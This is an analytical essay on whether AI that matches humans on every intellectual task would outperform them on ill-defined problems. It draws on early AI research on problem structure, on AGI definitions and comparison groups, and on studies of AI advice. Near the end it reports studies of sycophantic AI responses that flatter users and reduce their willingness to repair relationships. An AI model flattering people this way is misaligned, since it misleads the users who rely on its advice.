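# Whether AI that matches humans on every intellectual task would outperform them on ill-defined problems

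## The claim and what it takes for granted

Intellectual problems differ in how clearly anyone can say what would solve them. Proving a stated theorem is at one extreme, because mathematicians agree on what the theorem says, which logical steps a proof may use, and how to check it for gaps. Deciding which question is worth a career in mathematics is near the other extreme. People give reasons for such choices, and some turn out better than others, but there is no procedure for marking them right or wrong.

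The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, gives an example of each. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he had proved it with the help of Claude, the company's AI model. He published about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language for checking proofs. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small part of Lean, called the kernel, tests the chain of logic against basic axioms. Programmers have written the kernel in several languages, so a bug in one version is unlikely to recur in another. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the day after the announcement two organisations, one that develops Lean and one that uses it to formalise mathematics,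 certified that both the statement and the proof were correct.

Alpöge had chosen the problem long before. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* recounts that after he graduated from Harvard in 2014, he told a Turkish broadcaster that solving it was his dream. No proof assistant's kernel could have checked whether he had chosen well. A sensible adviser might have warned him against a conjecture that mathematicians had failed to resolve for a century and a half, and nobody knows what he would have done with a different one.

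Proving the hypothesis is a well-defined problem because it has a settled goal, known limits on what may be done, and an agreed test of whether someone has solved it. Choosing it as a life's work is an ill-defined problem because it lacks at least one of these. The claim is that an AI system that matches humans on every intellectual task would also outperform them on ill-defined problems.

Whether this claim is true matters to forecasters. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that the forecasting site Metaculus still put a proof at around 2035 shortly before Alpöge's announcement, and that in July its forecast had been in the 2040s. Forecasters were badly wrong about a well-defined problem. If the claim is true, they should probably also bring forward their dates for AI that chooses research programmes or sets policy. If it is false,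 their dates for well-defined and ill-defined problems could be far apart.

AI companies have a stake in the claim because some of their leaders now say that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with the breadth of human ability, is here or nearly here. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, suggested in September 2026 that people would look back on the company's GPT-6 Astra as perhaps the moment AGI was created. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived, as Revell's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026) reports. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind still expects it in 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). Whenever AGI arrives, what it means for everyone else depends on whether the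 claim is true. If it is, AGI would have better judgement than humans about what to study, how to govern and how to live, and people would have good reason to defer to it. Otherwise, people would have a very strong problem solver but would still need to choose and frame the problems themselves.

Sceptics reject the inference itself. In *Infinite midwit*, an essay in his newsletter Experimental History, the psychologist Adam Mastroianni argues that no amount of skill at checkable problems gives any skill at ill-defined ones.

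### The vocabulary

An AI system is software that does work for which people would otherwise use their minds. In 2026 the phrase usually means a model, which holds what the software has learned, plus the tools and instructions that its makers put around it. A language model is a model that works with text. Its makers train it to predict the next word in a passage. Musser explains in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that this task requires grammar and considerable knowledge of the world. Training means adjusting the model's internal numbers, step by step, to bring its outputs closer to the desired ones. Developers often follow next-word training with further training on a verifiable reward, which is a signal from an automatic check of whether an answer is right. A proof checker or the tests that come with a programming exercise can supply this signal, but no comparable check exists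 for whether a career was worth having.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. One benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, measures how efficiently a system learns new skills in unfamiliar, abstract puzzle environments. Live Science reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on it with a specialised layer of supporting software and 62.7% with the benchmark's neutral layer. The benchmark's organisers said that closed, deterministic puzzles do not capture the open-ended complexity of the real world. A high score on such a test is evidence about well-defined problems, and a separate argument is needed to extend it to ill-defined ones.

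The meaning of AGI is disputed, and *Unsocial Intelligence*, by Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, finds that definitions of the term embody a range of incompatible values and assumptions. Superintelligence is a stronger term for AI that far exceeds the best humans in practically every intellectual field. Musser points out that breadth and level are separate dimensions, since a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the earliest large language models were general but barely articulate. In ordinary talk people confuse the two, and Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many people who say "AGI" now mean superintelligence. In that sense of AGI, the claim is trivial or nearly so, because a system far better than the best humans at practically everything is by definition better at most ill-defined problems, so the claim is worth arguing about only if AGI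 means AI that matches humans.

### Two readings of "every intellectual task"

On an inclusive reading, "every intellectual task" covers ill-defined problems too, since choosing a research question and working out what to do about an ageing parent are plainly intellectual tasks. The system is then at least equal to humans on ill-defined problems by definition, because a system that chose research questions worse than people do would not match them on every intellectual task. Only the further claim that it would outperform them needs an argument.

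Ben Goertzel, one of the researchers who promoted the idea of AGI before companies took it up, told Musser that GPT-6 Astra does only what he could do himself, but faster. For finding a proof, faster is close to better, because a checker can identify the attempts that succeed and the system can discard the rest. But if someone is deciding how to live, getting advice as good as a friend's more quickly doesn't make the advice better. Speed could help if the system used the time it saved to compare many more options, but it would then have to tell the better options from the worse ones, which is the hard part of the problem when there is no agreed test.

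Under the inclusive reading, anyone who says that a particular system meets the definition has to show that it matches humans on ill-defined problems, and benchmark scores alone cannot show this.

If "task" means something testable, with an answer that a checker, a marking scheme or an agreed panel can grade, the premise is much easier to verify, at least in principle. Researchers could assemble ten thousand such tasks, from theorem proving to medical examinations, and compare the system's scores with people's. But the conclusion is about ill-defined problems. A system could equal people on all ten thousand tasks and still give poor advice about which theorem is worth proving. The claim's defenders therefore need a reason to think that performance on testable tasks carries over to ill-defined problems.

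Informed people treat this gap differently, as reactions to the Riemann proof show. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned about dangerous AI, said that the methods behind the proof should generalise to making AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", as quoted by thezvi. His claim covers only well-defined problems, but he still finds it alarming because he thinks they include making AI better at building AI. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, went further. He argued that if AI could help with a problem that difficult, the main remaining constraints would be specialised knowledge, technical infrastructure and experimentation, according to Anews' *Meta AI chief says superintelligence is coming* (2026). He did not include judgement about what to pursue. Wang may think that AI already has such judgement, or that it will come with the rest, but either view needs a defence.

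The leap is appealing partly because people think about problems in terms of difficulty. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, the mathematician Kit Yates (2026) expects people to remember the proof as the moment when AI overtook humans in "arguably the most difficult of human mental endeavours". If all problems lay on one scale of difficulty, whoever could solve the hardest could also solve the easier ones. But how hard a problem is and how well defined it is are different matters. The Riemann hypothesis went unproved for 167 years, though it was precisely stated the whole time. Experimental History's *Why aren't smart people happier?* gives "How do you host a good party" as an example of a poorly defined problem. Many people manage to do it, though no one could write the marking scheme.

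The two readings are easy to confuse. A company can cite test scores as evidence that a system has general intelligence, which supports the premise on the testable reading. A listener who takes "general intelligence" in the inclusive sense then concludes that the system must be at least as good as people at everything, including choosing a career. Each step sounds reasonable, but the meaning of "task" has shifted from testable tasks to all intellectual tasks.

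### Four assumptions

The full claim assumes that ill-defined problems are a single kind of problem, so that one general statement could be true of them all. The definition gives some reason to doubt this, because a problem can be ill-defined in several ways. A parent trying to stop a baby crying has a clear goal and a clear test of success, but no clear limits on what might be causing the crying or what might help. Someone asking how to live well may also lack a clear goal and a test of success. An AI system might do very well at the first problem and badly at the second.

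It is also disputed which problems count as well-defined. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede (2026) argue that a proof has to be shareable and intelligible and give people understanding, and that the Lean code does not succeed by that standard. Alpöge admits that he does not yet understand all the mathematics in his own proof. When he asked Claude to put it into words, he got 250,000 pages that he called an "unreadable travesty of 'slop'", according to Hindustan Times. Whether the formal proof is correct is about as well-defined as a question gets. How to explain it to a human reader is much less well-defined, and the project had very different results on the two.

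A further assumption is that "match" and "outperform" mean something where no agreed test exists. If an AI system and a professor each advise a graduate student on what to work on, and the student follows one of them and has a good career, nobody can rerun that career with the other advice. Comparison is still possible in some cases. Live Science's *An Anthropic mathematician claims to have proven the Riemann hypothesis* describes mathematical judgement as the ability to tell a correct but boring result from one that might change how people think about a whole area, and mathematicians would presumably agree in clear cases. Few would rank a routine variation on a known theorem above the Riemann hypothesis. In close cases, however, competent judges differ, and "outperform" may have no settled meaning.

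The claim also assumes that ability carries over from well-defined problems to ill-defined ones. Language models provide evidence that ability can spread. Agüera y Arcas stresses, in his conversation with Musser, that they can do things their makers never directly trained them to do. Whether ability also spreads from well-defined problems to ill-defined ones remains open. The Riemann proof is suggestive, but it supports both answers. Alpöge chose the problem and steered, and Claude did not work autonomously, which looks like a division of labour between human judgement and machine execution. By his own account, however, he led the work only as far as the right analogy with a simpler setting, and Claude then made tens of suggestions that left him in awe. Choosing a promising approach takes something like taste, even when the result can be checked. Since Alpöge has not published his prompts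 or said how much computing he used, outsiders cannot tell how much of that taste came from the model.

Finally, the claim assumes that what carries over from task to task is a single capacity, "general intelligence". This is a separate assumption, because ability could instead spread through many narrower links between tasks, such as shared vocabulary or borrowed methods. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel argue against ranking intelligence on a single scale. They say AI is likely to be a "strange intelligence", superhuman in some domains and below human level in others. If they are right, a long list of superhuman scores is much weaker evidence that an AI will do well on an unlisted task than the same list would be for a person.

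The testable reading requires all four assumptions. The inclusive reading requires less, because its premise already grants that the system is as good as people on ill-defined problems, so no ability has to carry over to them. But it depends more heavily on "match" having a meaning for such problems. Neither reading depends on whether AGI has arrived. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) reports that when Musk wrote in November 2026 that superintelligence was here, the AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that there were still no fully self-driving cars, though most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. Someone could accept LeCun's objection that today's systems don't match people and still believe that a system which did would choose better research questions than they do.

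## What makes a problem ill-defined

Researchers began to distinguish well-defined from ill-defined problems in the 1950s, because anyone who wanted to build a problem-solving machine had to define what a problem was. In *The Inversion of Functions Defined by Turing Machines* (1956), John McCarthy called a problem well-defined if there is a test for proposed solutions.

He made this precise with Turing machines, which are idealised computers that each follow a fixed list of simple instructions. The machines are numbered, and f_m(n) is the output of machine m when it starts from the number n. Machine m is the test, n is a proposed solution encoded as a number, and r is the output that means the solution passes. Solving the problem means finding an n for which f_m(n) = r. If n is a solution, the test must confirm this in a finite number of steps, but if it isn't, the test may run forever.

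A machine can solve any such problem that has a solution by trying the numbers in order. It runs the test on each number for a few steps and returns to it later for more, so a test that never ends doesn't hold up the others. If there is no solution, the search never ends. The method is too slow to be practical, and McCarthy compared it to looking for a proof by "checking in some order all possible English essays".

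*A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, the plan for the workshop that gave the field its name, uses the same criterion and specifies that the test should be mechanical. Marvin Minsky observed in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961) that all problems with such a test are trivial in one sense, since blind search will eventually find any solution that exists. In practice the search is far too large. He estimated that it would involve about 10⁴⁰ move choices for checkers and 10¹²⁰ for chess, and thought that even a computer made of every particle in the galaxy could not finish the chess search.

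McCarthy knew that his criterion left a lot out. In his 1982 *Commentary on "The inversion ..."*, he recalls that he wrote the paper in the summer of 1952 to clarify what "problem" meant, and that the approach didn't seem promising even then. He was more interested in methods that use knowledge of facts, but he couldn't make those ideas definite enough, so he settled for a narrower domain. He ends the paper by conceding that some worthwhile problems are not well-defined. His example is a problem with more or less satisfactory answers, where nobody can tell in a reasonable time whether a given answer could be improved.

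Minsky discussed an intermediate case, in which a machine cannot tell when a solution is good enough but can tell which of two attempts is better. There is still no goal, so the problem is not well-defined. But if the comparisons are consistent, so that A beats C whenever A beats B and B beats C, the machine can make progress and find the best solution it can within a time limit. Much ordinary work is like this. An editor may be sure that the second draft of an essay is better than the first without being able to say what would make the essay finished.

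### From open constraints to wicked problems

Herbert Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, credits Walter Reitman with the first extensive discussion of ill-defined problems, in the mid-1960s. Reitman had studied a composer who thought aloud while writing a fugue. The composer started with almost no constraints except that the result should be a fugue. This was an "open constraint", meaning that it was incompletely specified. Each decision about the piece then raised further constraints.

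Simon then listed what a problem needs to count as well structured, his term for well-defined. Several items refer to a "problem space", a representation of the situations a solver can be in and the moves between them.

1. There is a definite criterion for testing any proposed solution, and a mechanical way to apply it.
2. A problem space can represent the starting point, the goal, and every state that the solver might reach or consider.
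3. It can represent the moves between states, including moves that the solver might consider but that break the rules.
4. One or more problem spaces can represent any knowledge that the solver could acquire about the problem.
5. If the solver acts on the outside world, its model of what each action does is completely accurate.
6. All of this takes only a practicable amount of computation and search.

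Very few problems meet all six requirements. Even finding a proof in formal logic, which meets the first because a mechanical checker can test the result, can fail the fourth. The rules fix which steps may appear in the proof, but they do not limit what may help someone find it. A mathematician can reason about the logical system from outside, or borrow an idea from the proof of a different theorem. Simon remarks that ingenuity generally means going beyond the original problem space. Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem fits this description, since the theorem is about powers of whole numbers and he proved it using the theory of elliptic curves.

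Designing a house falls further short of the criteria for a well-defined problem. At the start, there is no definite criterion for judging a design, and no one could list every structure and material an architect might consider, which for Simon include geodesic domes, ice and camel hides. Drawings and models predict the finished building only roughly. Simon notes that Frank Lloyd Wright's roofs often leaked, though he presumably did not design them to.

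In the same year, Rittel and Webber (1973), in *Dilemmas in a general theory of planning*, described "wicked" problems in social policy. Such a problem has no definitive formulation and no rule for when to stop. Its solutions are better or worse rather than true or false, and there is no immediate or ultimate test of them. A city that sets out to reduce homelessness, for example, can always do more, and it usually stops because the money or political support has run out. Simon's architect starts without a criterion for judging solutions but may agree on one with the client along the way, whereas a city's residents may never agree on one.

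Mastroianni's essay in Experimental History gives a more recent list, meant to explain what intelligence test items have in common. He says that well-defined problems have stable relationships between their variables. People agree on whether they are problems and whether someone has solved them. They have clear boundaries, meaning that the relevant information and possible actions are both finite. They are also repeatable, so the process for solving them stays the same even if the details change. His main example of a problem with none of these features is how to live a life one likes. What makes one person happy may make another miserable, what worked at 21 may not work at 31, and nobody else can be sure whether a person has solved it.

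### Five features that can come apart

These accounts overlap, and five features cover most of what they list. The goal may be unclear. People may dispute what counts as success. The possible actions and relevant information may be open-ended. The problem may never recur in the same form. Feedback may arrive late or not at all.

A problem can have one of these features with few or none of the others. When a video game's goal is not stated, the player has to work it out, but the program contains an exact test of success, the controls are few, and the player can start again. Three siblings who divide their parents' savings have the clear goal of dividing the money fairly and a limited number of ways to split it, but they may disagree about whether fairness means equal shares or more for the sibling who has least. When a baby cries, only the range of possible causes and remedies is open. Someone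 who bets on the population of Brazil in 2060 faces a precise question with an agreed way to settle it, but has to wait decades for the answer.

A problem can be well-defined without being repeated. Mastroianni counts landing on the moon among the well-defined problems that people have solved, yet the first crew to land there had no earlier landing to copy. Engineers could rehearse parts of the mission, but people can also rehearse parts of many problems that he would call poorly defined, such as a first date or a difficult conversation. Repeating a problem does give people a chance to learn which methods work.

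If a well-defined problem is one with a settled goal, known limits on what may be done and an agreed test, then a problem is ill-defined when it lacks any of these. A lack of repetition and late feedback make it harder for people and machines to learn from experience, but the problem may still be well-defined. The exception is when feedback never comes, because a test that nobody can ever apply can't show whether the problem has been solved, even if everyone agrees that it would be the right test.

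### Hard, long, uncertain and underspecified problems

A hard problem can still be well-defined. The rules of chess fit on a page, but by Minsky's figure no computer could finish the search. Hambrick, Burgoyne and Altmann, in *Problem-Solving and Intelligence*, also distinguish the number of steps in a problem from whether its goal and the path to it are clear. Among well-defined problems, adding two numbers is short and filling out a tax return is long. Among ill-defined ones, they count a personal essay for a college application as relatively simple and planning for retirement as more complex. They treat novelty as a further dimension, which depends on how much of the solver's existing knowledge applies.

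Uncertainty is harder to separate from ill-definedness, because Simon's fifth requirement is a completely accurate model of the world. By that standard backgammon is ill structured, since nobody can predict the dice. But a backgammon player knows what counts as winning, which moves are allowed, and how likely each roll is, so chance makes the result uncertain without making the problem less definite. A problem does become less definite when the solver cannot list what might happen, as when an architect does not foresee how city air will discolour a façade, because the range of relevant information is then open.

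Some problems only look ill-defined because someone has left out a detail. If a client asks for a translation and forgets to say into which language, one question settles the matter. Simon thought that talking to the client does not usually settle an architect's problem. The client gives a family size and a budget, but however long they talk, the goals of the design stay "quite incompletely specified". Often this is because the client will only find out what they want when they see some designs.

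There is some experimental evidence that a problem can stay ill-defined even when the solver can ask for missing information. Goel (1992), in *Comparison of Well-Structured & Ill-Structured Task Environments and Problem Spaces*, asked expert designers to think aloud while they worked for two to three hours on a one-page brief. An architect, for example, had to design an automated post office for the Berkeley campus. The experimenter played the client and answered every question, but the designers still had to decide for themselves when a design was finished and how to evaluate it. They drew on personal preference, professional standards and what they thought the client expected. Sometimes they tried to change the client's expectations to suit a solution they already knew.

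### Some cases compared

| Case | Goal | Standard of success | Actions and information | Repetition | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing one chess move | Find the best move | Definite in principle, usually too costly to apply | Fixed set of legal moves | Same rules, often a new position | The reply comes soon, the result later |
| Playing a whole chess game | Win | Agreed | Fixed rules, unpredictable opponent | Frequent | The result comes at the end |
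| Designing a house | Partly unformed | Client and architect may differ | Open | New site and new client | Mostly after people move in |
| Landing on the moon when it might be a god | Barely intelligible | None | Unknown | None | None |
| Landing on the moon in the 1960s | Clear | Agreed | Wide, within known physics | First attempt, with rehearsals | Quick and definite |
| Raising a child | Disputed, and changes as the child grows | Disputed | Open | Every child is different | Some daily, much of it decades later |
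| Playing a video game with a hidden goal | Definite but unknown to the player | Fixed by the program | Few controls, unknown rules | The player can restart | Quick, once the player does something that counts |

Both chess problems are well-defined on the three-part definition, but Simon disagrees about the whole game. He calls chess well structured "in the small" and ill structured "in the large". A chess program of his day could not compute the best move, so it chose the move that scored highest on an approximate formula. Choosing that move was a well structured problem. Over a whole game, however, the opponent does unexpected things, moves cannot be taken back, and the player has to keep reworking what the problem is. These features describe what the game is like for a player with limited foresight, and the players still agree on what checkmate is. If chess programs had mastered ill-defined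 problems by Simon's classification, it would be in a much weaker sense of the term than the one that applies to raising a child.

The video game is a similar borderline case, and the puzzle environments of the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark are close to it. Psychologists have built many tasks in which people must explore to learn the rules. Hambrick and colleagues describe one in which people run a simulated clothing company for twelve virtual months and see how their decisions on hiring, prices and advertising change its value. In another, people feed imaginary animals different foods, learn what each food does, and then try to reach a target. People start these tasks without knowing the rules, much as parents do, but the designer has fixed every rule and can score every attempt, while no one has a rule for scoring parenting.

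The two moon rows show how knowledge can turn an ill-defined problem into a well-defined one. Mastroianni says the question of how to land on the moon "only makes sense" to someone who knows the moon is a big rock. He adds that most well-defined problems were once poorly defined. Once astronomy and physics had supplied the missing knowledge, no one needed to argue about what landing meant.

### Is there a boundary?

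Simon's main thesis is that no real boundary separates well structured from ill structured problems. Theorem proving and chess, the standard examples of well structured problems, meet his requirements only partly. Design is usually considered ill structured, yet an architect divides it into smaller problems, such as planning the heating, that are fairly well structured while the architect works on them. He also holds that how well structured a problem is depends on the solver, because a more powerful solver can carry out more computation in practice. He concludes that the only real difference may be how much potentially relevant knowledge a solver has to draw on, and that AI would need no fundamentally new methods to handle ill structured problems.

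The argument is more convincing about well-defined problems than about ill-defined ones. It shows that solving a precisely stated problem can take a lot of improvisation, but not that ill-defined problems are untidy only because so much knowledge is relevant to them. More knowledge would help an architect predict which roofs will leak, but it would not settle whether the client should want a garden or a garage.

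Goel thought Simon had overlooked a difference between games and design. In a puzzle or game, the constraints help define the task, so a player who moves a rook diagonally is no longer playing chess. In design, most constraints are negotiable. An architect who persuades a client to renovate the old house instead of building a new one is still doing an architect's job. Natural laws are not negotiable, but they leave most of the design undecided.

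Goel also looked for this difference in how people think. He compared three of the designers with two undergraduates who were solving a puzzle in which each letter stands for a digit and DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT. Overt deduction accounted for 41% of the statements in the puzzle sessions and 1.3% in the design sessions. The architect divided the post office into 34 parts and considered only 7.4% of the possible connections between them. One of the puzzle solvers had six parts, the columns of the sum, and considered 20% of the connections. Goel argues that people have to deal with logical connections, while a designer can choose which connections to ignore.

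The difference in deduction is striking, but the sample was five people. The designers were also experts working on long tasks, while the puzzle solvers were students working on a short one, so expertise or the size of the task could explain part of the result. Goel also reports that the two kinds of work are hard to tell apart from single steps. The contrast appears only in the larger pattern, where designers build up a solution gradually and puzzle solvers abandon one failed path after another.

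Simon could still be right about the elementary steps. In *Knowledge and Processes in Design*, Pirolli (1992) describes a program of about 300 rules that he and a colleague wrote to simulate one expert designing a course on a text editor. They wanted it to produce the same written output as the expert, in the same order. The program is a useful check that ordinary computational steps can add up to a piece of design. But they built it around one session that had already taken place, so it provides little evidence about whether such a program could produce a good course for a different client.

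In *The Structure of Ill-Structured (and Well-Structured) Problems Revisited*, Reed (2015) reviewed research on puzzles, classroom problems and design. He partly agreed with Simon, concluding that the same principles of information processing apply to all problems but apply differently as problems become more ill structured. This is compatible with Goel's findings, and it implies that well-structured and ill-structured problems differ in degree.

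If the difference between well-defined and ill-defined problems is one of degree, AI might outperform people on some ill-defined problems but not others. An AI system could be far ahead of people at proving theorems, slightly ahead at designing houses, and no better at advising someone how to live. Even without a sharp boundary, an advantage on well-defined problems need not extend to the most ill-defined ones. But a difference of degree creates a difficulty for Mastroianni, who says that the two kinds of problem require completely different skills. He needs to explain where one set of skills stops being useful and the other is needed instead.

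If ill-definedness also depends on the solver, a problem that is ill-defined for a person might not be for an AI system. Checkers is a modest example. In 1961 Minsky considered a complete search of the game infeasible, but in 2007 a computer program proved that neither side can force a win. With enough computing power and knowledge, a machine might also find the hidden rules of a game or foresee the leaks in a roof. These problems are unclear because the solver doesn't know something that has a definite answer.

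The siblings with the inheritance, by contrast, could know every fact about the money and about each other and still disagree about what is fair. An AI system that knew more than any of them might help them agree on a standard, but it would have to persuade them, and they might also dispute whether the standard they had accepted was fair.

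## What it means to match humans and to outperform them

People's abilities vary so much that "matches humans" has no definite meaning without saying which humans. Most adults could not prove a theorem from a graduate textbook, so a system that matched the median adult at proving theorems would be no use to a mathematician. One as good as the best living mathematician would outperform almost everyone at that task.

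Researchers have proposed different groups of people to compare AI with. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, would use a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets the standard at a "well-educated adult". Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, compare a system only with adults who have the relevant skill, so they would judge its English prose against people who are literate and fluent in English. This rule raises the standard a lot for proving theorems, which few people can do, but hardly at all for advising a friend, which nearly every adult has done.

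Anthony Aguirre sets a much higher bar in Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?*. He argues that there is no single human level, and he defines full AGI as performance at or above that of top experts on essentially all cognitive tasks. No person can do this, and it would take a large collection of experts to match such a system. In an article for the University of California San Diego, Johnson reports that four academics there instead compare AI with individual humans, none of whom can do every cognitive task, and conclude that current language models already have general intelligence. People therefore disagree about whether AGI has arrived partly because they disagree about whom to compare it with.

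### Three people and four tasks

An invented example shows how much depends on this choice. Three people, A, B and C, each do four tasks and get a score out of 100 for each one. One task is an essay, but it has a set question and a marking scheme, so advising a friend is the only ill-defined task. The example assumes for now that the scores for advice are meaningful.

| | Proof | Diagnosis | Essay | Advising a friend | Average |
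|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 40 | 60 | 50 | 60 |
| B | 30 | 85 | 50 | 70 | 58.75 |
| C | 40 | 50 | 80 | 60 | 57.5 |
| System at the median on each task | 40 | 50 | 60 | 60 | 52.5 |
| System equal to the best person on each task | 90 | 85 | 80 | 70 | 81.25 |

The system that scores the median on each task has a lower average than any of the three people, because each person has a speciality and the median doesn't depend on how far ahead the top scorer is. A's score for proof could fall from 90 to 50 and the median would still be 40. If one person came top at everything and another came last at everything, the median system would match the third person on every task.

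Burnell and colleagues divide thinking into ten faculties, such as memory and reasoning, and describe a system above the median on all ten as matching at least half of the human sample. That is true of each faculty separately, but in the example everyone beats the median system at something: A at proof, B at diagnosis and advice, and C at essays. Up to half of people can beat a median system on each faculty, so two faculties can be enough for everyone to beat it somewhere. This is much less common with a system at the 99th percentile, because at most 1% of people can beat it on each faculty, so at least 90% can't beat it on any of the ten.

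The averages also give every task the same weight. If advising counted for half of the total and the other three tasks shared the rest equally, B would lead with 62.5, and A would fall from first of the three people to last, with 56.7. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, builds this dependence into a definition. With the symbols slightly changed, he measures a system's generality as

G = E_{τ∼μ}[Π(τ, S, R)],

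which is the average performance Π of system S over tasks τ, when μ gives how often each task comes up and R is the budget of computing, time and tools. He argues that a claim of generality that leaves these unstated is undefined, so it can't even be false.

The system that equals the best person on each task averages 81.25, far above any of the three people. The three could reach the same average as a team by giving each task to whoever is best at it. The system only ties with B on advising, so its lead over B comes entirely from the other tasks.

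The system does beat A and C at advising. So if the premise is that a system matches the best person at each task, and the conclusion is that it beats a typical person on ill-defined problems, the claim is trivially true, because the best advisers already give better advice than typical ones. If the premise and conclusion use the same comparison group, the system would have to score more than 70, and the premise gives no reason to expect that.

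How well "the best person" does also depends on how many people try. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) compare AI systems with human experts at designing machine-learning experiments. They recruited 24 experts for eight tasks and used the best attempt at each task as their baseline. With ten experts per task instead of about three, the baseline would probably have been higher. Burnell and colleagues prefer a high percentile to the top score in a sample, partly because the margin of error on a maximum is hard to estimate.

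### Single tasks and whole jobs

Scores on separate tasks may not predict how well someone does a job that combines them. Suppose a job needs all four tasks in the example, and the result is only as good as its weakest part. A, C and the median system then each score 40, and B scores 30, so the system moves from last place to a tie for first.

A job also includes work that nobody has written down as a task, such as noticing what needs doing. Jaffe and Sherburn define research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. Their benchmark supplies the problem and tests the rest. This makes scoring possible, but it leaves out choosing the problem, which is probably the most ill-defined part of a researcher's job. Burnell and colleagues accept that testing separate abilities cannot replace testing a system on the work it will actually do.

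Comparing whole jobs has drawbacks too. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". Morris and colleagues object that some tasks that require intelligence, such as those that call for emotional intelligence, may have no well-defined economic value. Advising a friend, for example, is unpaid and so might not count. People who design surveys of AI forecasters also have to choose between asking about tasks and asking about occupations.

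### Four standards of success

In the example, advice that scores 70 is by assumption better than advice that scores 60. In practice, someone has to decide what makes one piece of advice better than another. They could judge it by how things turn out, by which advice experts prefer when they don't know who wrote it, by what the person with the problem thinks, or by what people agree on after reflection.

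Outcomes seem the most objective of these, and researchers can measure them by giving different advice to large random groups and comparing the averages. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025), Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues had 2,302 people in the UK talk to OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and a control group discussed hobbies. About three quarters of those who discussed a problem later said they had followed the advice. Two to three weeks after the conversation, their well-being was no better than the control group's.

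The trial had no group that got advice from people, so a friend's advice might have done no better. Well-being after three weeks is also a narrow measure. Advice to leave a bad job could be right and still lead to a miserable month. Anyone who judges advice by outcomes has to decide which outcomes count and when to measure them, and for an ill-defined problem people may disagree about both.

Expert preference is quicker to collect. In *When AI Gives Advice*, experts ranked advice from language models above the most popular advice on Reddit. But experts disagree with each other. For *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of tasks from real occupations, experts ranked pieces of work without knowing whether a person or an AI had produced them, and two graders agreed 71% of the time. Graders guessing between two pieces of work would agree half the time. Experts also see only the advice or the finished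 work, not what happens when someone acts on it.

People like advice that flatters them, which is a problem with the natural practice of deferring to them on how to live their own lives. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 participants, who either read AI responses to an imagined conflict or discussed a real conflict of their own with an AI. Participants rated flattering responses about 9% higher in quality than non-flattering ones. But the flattering responses reduced their willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 28% for the imagined conflicts and 10% for the real ones.

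Less willingness to apologise is a bad result only if the person was in the wrong. Cheng and colleagues chose imagined conflicts in which online readers had blamed the person asking, but for the real conflicts, nobody heard the other side. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that users' preferences don't track the quality of advice. When people could choose between styles of AI response, most chose the flattering one because it made them feel understood, rather than because its advice was good.

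Reflection might correct for some of this. Judges could hear each other's reasons, take time to think and see whether they come to agree. But people can also come to agree because one of them is forceful or because an AI system is persuasive. It would help to have several groups reflect separately and check whether they reach the same view.

These standards can give opposite answers, as *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) showed for research ideas. Experts had scored ideas for studies of language models and related software without knowing which came from researchers and which from an AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The AI ideas averaged 5.38 out of 10 and the human ideas 4.60. Si and colleagues then randomly assigned 43 of the ideas to other researchers, who each spent about 100 hours carrying one out and writing a short paper. New reviewers, who also didn't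 know where the ideas came from, scored the finished projects higher for the human ideas (3.97) than for the AI ideas (3.41).

The reversal could be chance, because the difference is not statistically significant when each idea counts once. But scores fell significantly more for the AI ideas than for the human ones, and scores before the ideas were carried out were mostly only weakly related to scores afterward. So the AI outperformed people by the standard of expert preference, but not once reviewers could see results. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an old model, and newer ones may produce ideas that hold up better. The conflict between the standards would still matter, because nobody could tell from the initial scores alone whether the ideas would hold up. The final reviews were also only a partial measure of outcomes, since they did not cover whether the work later influenced anyone.

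For research ideas, results seem the better standard, because the point of an idea is the work it leads to. For decisions about how to live, what the person thinks after reflection is a better standard than results. One standard probably doesn't suit every ill-defined problem, so anyone who makes the claim should say which standard they mean for which problems.

### When neither answer is better

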